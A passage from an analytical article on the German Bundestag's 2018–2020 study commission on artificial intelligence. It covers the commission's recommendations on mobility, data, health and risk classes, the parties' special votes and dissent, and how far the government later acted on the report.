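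The group wanted to use AI to connect different kinds of transport. A single platform might let someone in a village book a shared minibus to the nearest station, a train to the city and a hired bicycle for the last kilometre. That requires the bus company, the railway and the bicycle firm to share timetables and live data in a common format. The group therefore called for freely available data and standardised data exchange, which would also help new companies enter the market. It suggested European-level rules of conduct to stop large mobility platforms from entrenching monopolies.

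The group paid particular attention to rural areas. It recommended support for car-sharing and for ride pooling, in which software combines several people's trips in one vehicle. It wanted to expand self-driving public transport and turn rural pilot projects into regular services, for example on fixed routes between transport hubs. It proposed tax incentives and clearer liability rules for private car-sharing. Because these services depend on mobile coverage, the group also made the expansion of digital infrastructure a priority.

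The group wanted the federal government, as owner of Deutsche Bahn, to make the company adopt available AI as quickly as possible and set milestones for future use. The group hoped this would improve safety, punctuality and efficiency on an overloaded rail network.

The group was less precise about self-driving cars. It wanted lawmakers to check which existing liability rules applied and then provide clear rules, so that courts would rarely have to settle matters after an accident. It wanted certification of AI systems to begin with the existing standards for systems without AI, to avoid slowing development. The group admitted that there was almost no research on the verification and validation of AI systems, and called for a funding programme.

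The two recommendations are in tension. Engineers can test a conventional brake controller against a written specification of what it should do in each case. A learning system that recognises pedestrians has no such specification, and it may fail to recognise a person pushing a bicycle at dusk because its training data contained too few examples. Existing standards can still cover the brakes, the wiring and the response to a failed sensor. They are a reasonable minimum, but meeting them would not show that the car can recognise what is in front of it.

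Self-driving cars are not necessarily good for the climate. The commission's general report estimated that their computers need about 2,500 watts, or 10 to 20 per cent of the power required for driving. Smoother driving or shared trips would have to save more than that for the technology to reduce energy use. The mobility group also warned of rebound effects, in which a more convenient service leads people to travel more. For example, commuters who can sleep in the car may be willing to live farther from work. Germany's law on autonomous driving, which came into force in July 2021, contained no safeguards to ensure that self-driving vehicles would make transport more sustainable.

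## Dissent in the final report and the verdict on the commission

On 28 October 2020 the commission's chair, Daniela Kolbe of the SPD, handed the final report to the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble (Bundestag, 2020). The report was about 800 pages long and contained the agreed text, the 71 special votes and six replies to them.

A group could approve the report and still attach special votes. In the Bundestag debate on 5 November (*Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung*, 2020), Peter Felser said the AfD had approved the report and attached several, and he called the text the lowest common denominator of all the groups. Mario Brandenburg said the FDP had used special votes sparingly, and that it made no sense to look for a compromise for two years and then write a treatise on how one would have done everything better. The number of special votes a group attached therefore depended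 partly on what it thought they were for, and is a poor measure of how much it disagreed.

### Who signed what

Members filed three special votes against the executive summary, two from the CDU/CSU side and one from Die Linke. Die Linke's objects to the chapter on business and work. According to the Bundestag's English version of the summary, Sitte, Tatti and Butollo signed Die Linke's vote, but Domscheit-Berg and Katharina Zweig did not. Tatti and Butollo had covered both fields in the project groups, but Sitte had worked on health and media, so the division of subjects does not fully explain who signed. The missing signature does not show that Domscheit-Berg agreed with the chapter.

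That chapter describes start-ups as a major force behind AI and recommends giving them more public contracts. It also includes points that Die Linke had reason to like, such as wider co-determination and an expert commission on social insurance in the next parliament. Sitte told the Bundestag that conflict had been especially sharp in the groups on work and the economy, and that the majority had in the end followed a *Standortlogik*, a way of thinking in which countries compete as places to do business.

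Eight CDU/CSU members of the Bundestag signed both of their group's special votes. The experts evidently decided case by case, since six signed the vote on data but only four of them signed the one on media. The two who signed only the vote on data, Alexander Filipović and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, were both media scholars.

### How much data to collect

The CDU/CSU's special vote on data also covers the general report's recommendations on law. The majority wanted to preserve the General Data Protection Regulation's balance between data protection and innovation. Industry codes of conduct and certification would specify how its rules apply to AI. These voluntary commitments would be evaluated after five years, and lawmakers would replace them with binding rules if necessary.

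Nadine Schön said in the debate that the CDU/CSU instead wanted policy to move from data minimisation to "data care" (*Datensorgfalt*), with shared pools of data and trustees to manage them. Data minimisation means that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. For example, a hospital that trains software to find pneumonia on X-rays needs the images and the diagnoses, but it would have to justify keeping the patients' occupations. Under Schön's approach it could presumably keep more, provided it protected the data.

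This view has some merit, because researchers often cannot tell in advance which details will matter. But careful handling can fail, and a hospital avoids the risk of theft if it never keeps the record. The majority hoped to get more data through better anonymisation, trust centres and voluntary sharing between companies, without reopening the debate about the principle.

Voluntary sharing also has limits. In a passage of the general report that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the commission observed that companies with large stores of data have a lead that others can hardly challenge. Smaller rivals could pool their data, but they often hold back for fear of breaking competition law. Clearer law would help them, but it would not give a large platform any reason to share with them. For that, the state would need to create a right of access. The executive summary mentions both voluntary sharing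 and access rights, joined by an "or", without stating a preference.

Sitte wanted firmer action here. She argued that individual applications "made in Germany" could not compete with the concentration of power in the data economy, so Europe had to cooperate and regulate a platform market that a few companies dominated. She contrasted this approach with total political surveillance in China and total commercial exploitation in the United States. The commission had drawn much the same contrast in its agreed text on open data. The members largely shared the aim but differed over how far the state should intervene to reach it.

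### Health data

Speakers from several groups praised the chapter on health. Kolbe called its account of the opportunities extremely consensual, and Brandenburg thought it a really great report. The project group had listed people's fears about AI in medicine, including the "transparent patient", detailed forecasts of a person's life expectancy and a loss of humanity in care. In its summary, the group insisted that AI was not an end in itself and should give staff more time for patients.

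The commission's main proposal was to let patients voluntarily release their data in stages and withdraw their consent later. Developers would draw on a national health care register or a group of linked registers. This gave something to both the members who wanted more data for research and those who worried about control, which probably helps explain their agreement.

When a patient withdraws permission, however, the register can delete the record but not what a model has already learned from it. Retraining the model after each withdrawal would be expensive. Relying on consent can also distort the data. If chronically ill people are more willing to take part than healthy ones, or if few recent immigrants hear of the scheme, the software will learn from an unrepresentative group of patients.

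### Whether to set risk classes in advance

The members' most important disagreement in the general report was over the Data Ethics Commission's proposal to set risk classes in advance. The proposal had five levels, from systems that need no special rules to systems that the state should ban.

The dispute split the governing coalition. René Röspel of the SPD invoked the precautionary principle and asked for graded risk management. Schön rejected finely divided risk classes and wanted rules to depend on the specific context of use. Brandenburg cited advance regulation as one reason for the FDP's special vote. He said that few Germans had enough experience of AI to judge it and that Germany was not leading in many areas. He compared regulating in advance to coming last in a race and demanding a speed limit for everyone else.

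Sitte took the opposite side. She said experts had already developed risk models for sensitive areas such as health care, finance and public institutions, and politicians now had to decide. She argued that the state should regulate more firmly as the risk increases, and that the commission should have worked on this more intensively.

Schön's and Sitte's positions were closer than they sounded. Face-comparison software can unlock a phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd, and no sensible scheme would put both uses in one class. Classes that apply to uses therefore take account of context. The remaining question is who decides and when. Under a general scheme, a developer has to establish the class before selling the product. The commission preferred to extend each sector's existing rules and leave supervision mainly to the authorities that already knew the sector.

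That works well for medical devices, whose regulators understand the consequences of a missed tumour, but less well for recruitment software, which no comparable authority approves. Brandenburg's race has a similar weakness. People may well learn to judge AI by using it, but an applicant rejected by a faulty system is harmed in the process without having chosen to take part.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines elements of both positions. It fixes the categories in advance, as Sitte's argument required, but bases them largely on use, and its most detailed obligations apply to high-risk systems.

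### Platforms, filters and the news

The second CDU/CSU special vote concerns the summary's chapter on people and society and the media group's recommendations on media markets. The CDU/CSU members were probably objecting to a proposed digital tax on the AI-based services of platforms and social media companies, since it is the only measure in that chapter aimed directly at media markets. The majority argued that these services give the platforms a disproportionate share of advertising, at the expense of media diversity.

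Other groups had different complaints. Anna Christmann said the Greens had used a special vote to demand clear rules for AI that determines which information, or disinformation, people see. Felser was more worried about suppression, naming freedom of opinion as one of the AfD's four priorities and pointing to Twitter's action against Donald Trump the day before. These demands are in tension, because Felser's side would see a rule that makes platforms hold back disinformation as suppression.

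The commission wanted to prevent the uncontrolled use of upload filters, which check material before a platform publishes it, wherever a judgement depends on context. Software could sort material for a human reviewer, but should delete or block by itself only what would be unacceptable in every conceivable context. A film clip may be a pirated copy in one post and a lawful quotation in a review, so recognising the clip is not enough to establish whether its use is lawful. Tatti had opposed upload filters in 2018 for a different reason, arguing that only the largest companies could afford them.

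In *Nicht besonders clever*, published in the left-wing weekly Jungle World, Hoffmann (2020) criticised the media chapter, arguing that the commission had no convincing answers on programs that write articles and algorithms that influence what readers see. The criticism seems fair for some of the chapter. According to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“* (2020), the project group agreed that people must be able to find the work of publishers, public broadcasters and other quality media on every network. It proposed to ensure this through "suitable measures", but did not specify who decides what counts as quality or what a platform must do. The recommendation on upload filters, by contrast, is specific enough for a legislator to start drafting a law from it.

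### Die Linke's verdict

Domscheit-Berg was not among the fifteen speakers on 5 November, so the record of the debate contains no verdict from her. Sitte was the only speaker for Die Linke. She had also summed up for the group at the public presentation on 28 September, on a panel with Brandenburg and Ronja Kemmer scheduled for fifteen minutes. The judgement below is Sitte's, given on behalf of the group.

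Sitte thought the Bundestag had been right to set up the commission, because she considered machine learning an epochal technology. Her harshest criticism was that the majority had put off involving the public for at least a year and a half, until there were results. She said this must never happen again in a study commission. Brandenburg, whose party had been less insistent on the point, also wished there had been more public participation, and Christmann said the online consultation had come much too late.

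The dates largely support Sitte's criticism. The commission opened its online platform in spring 2020, about eighteen months after its first meeting. By then the groups on the economy and the state had published their provisional results. The groups on labour and mobility were still meeting, however, so it was not too late for the public to contribute to their work. The pandemic further limited public participation by forcing the commission to abandon its planned focus groups.

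Sitte said that Die Linke had constantly had to press for the common good and that the commission had missed a chance. She warned that AI would deepen existing conflicts. She also wanted society to keep access to algorithms and political control over AI systems, because biased data or faulty programming could lead to highly questionable results. The remedies the commission agreed on included making research on detecting discrimination part of everyday software development. This would help developers who want to avoid bias, while Sitte's demand is aimed at the rest. For a learning system, however, access to the code would not be enough. Outsiders would also need the training data, or at least the chance to test the system on their own cases.

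Sitte also found the commission too timid on sustainability. The commission had recommended better figures on AI's energy consumption, more money for sustainable computing and a possible "Sustainable AI" brand for energy- and resource-efficient applications. Sitte wanted AI to contribute to a social and ecological transformation of the economy, and blamed an ideology of unchecked growth. The brand would not meet that objection, because an efficient system for selling more goods could earn the label and still increase consumption. Christmann was more satisfied, since the Greens had successfully pushed for separate chapters on climate and the pandemic.

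Sitte also made clear Die Linke's position on autonomous weapons, an issue that had split the project group on the state. She thought the term *Ächtung* was far too vague and wanted the commission to urge the government to demand an immediate ban as the starting point for negotiations. Members of the Greens joined in the applause.

Domscheit-Berg signed some of the group's later demands. With Sitte, Nicole Gohlke and others, she tabled a motion to regulate AI "sustainably and in a socially just way", which the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) covers. The motion sought a formal opinion from the Bundestag on the draft AI Act, which the government would have had to take into account in the European negotiations. The motion's title echoes Sitte's complaints of 2020, but the motion is evidence of what Domscheit-Berg wanted from European law three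 years later, not of how she rated the commission.

### Praise from industry and the coalition

Bitkom, the digital industry's association, was much happier with the report. In a statement published on the day of the handover, its president, Achim Berg, called the report a mammoth work that gave a unique overview of AI and of possible policies, and a reference work of lasting value (Bitkom 2020). Berg chiefly praised the report's breadth, which did not commit Bitkom to every proposal in it, and he is unlikely to have meant to endorse the digital tax.

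In his statement for the SPD parliamentary group, Röspel recalled two years in which the members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled. Kolbe told the Bundestag that the report had turned out well, and urged specialists in every field to read it and put it into practice quickly. Brandenburg joked that the commission had discussed high technology for two years and produced 800 pages of low technology, namely paper. Schön cited a survey in which two out of three respondents wanted to use AI's opportunities, whereas opinion had been about evenly divided two years earlier. She admitted that it would be presumptuous to credit the commission alone for this shift. The commission probably had little to do with it, since the public saw little of its work.

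### What the government took up

Brandenburg counted more than 230 proposals in the report. Some members of the Bundestag had already urged the government to act on the commission's recommendations at once, before others settled matters in ways that might harm the common good. They did so in questions that the Bundestag (2020) printed with the research ministry's answer of 9 April, when the commission was still half a year from reporting and only some of its groups had published even provisional results.

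In September 2020, the coalition groups, CDU/CSU and SPD, also tabled their own motion on the European Commission's white paper on AI. They took this position on European AI policy several weeks before receiving the report of the study commission they had founded to advise on the subject.

The labour group had asked for easier access to experts, and at least one later law matches that recommendation. Since June 2021, a works council that has to assess its employer's use of AI no longer needs to prove that it requires an outside expert. The SPD and the unions also wanted easier access, so the commission may not have brought about the change.

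The record looks weaker in public administration, Domscheit-Berg's field on the commission. Between 2022 and 2024, Die Linke repeatedly asked the government where it was using AI and learned that federal bodies already had more than 200 applications in operation. In a paper printed by the Bundestag, the party complained that the government had not adopted the commission's many recommendations for the public sector to a corresponding extent.

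That is an opposition party's assessment, and the number of applications is not enough to prove it. Many of the 200 may be harmless tools for translating or sorting documents. A fair test would be to check, for each system that affects people's rights, whether the authority defined a measure of fairness before buying it, assigned it a risk class and kept evaluating its results, as the project group had asked.
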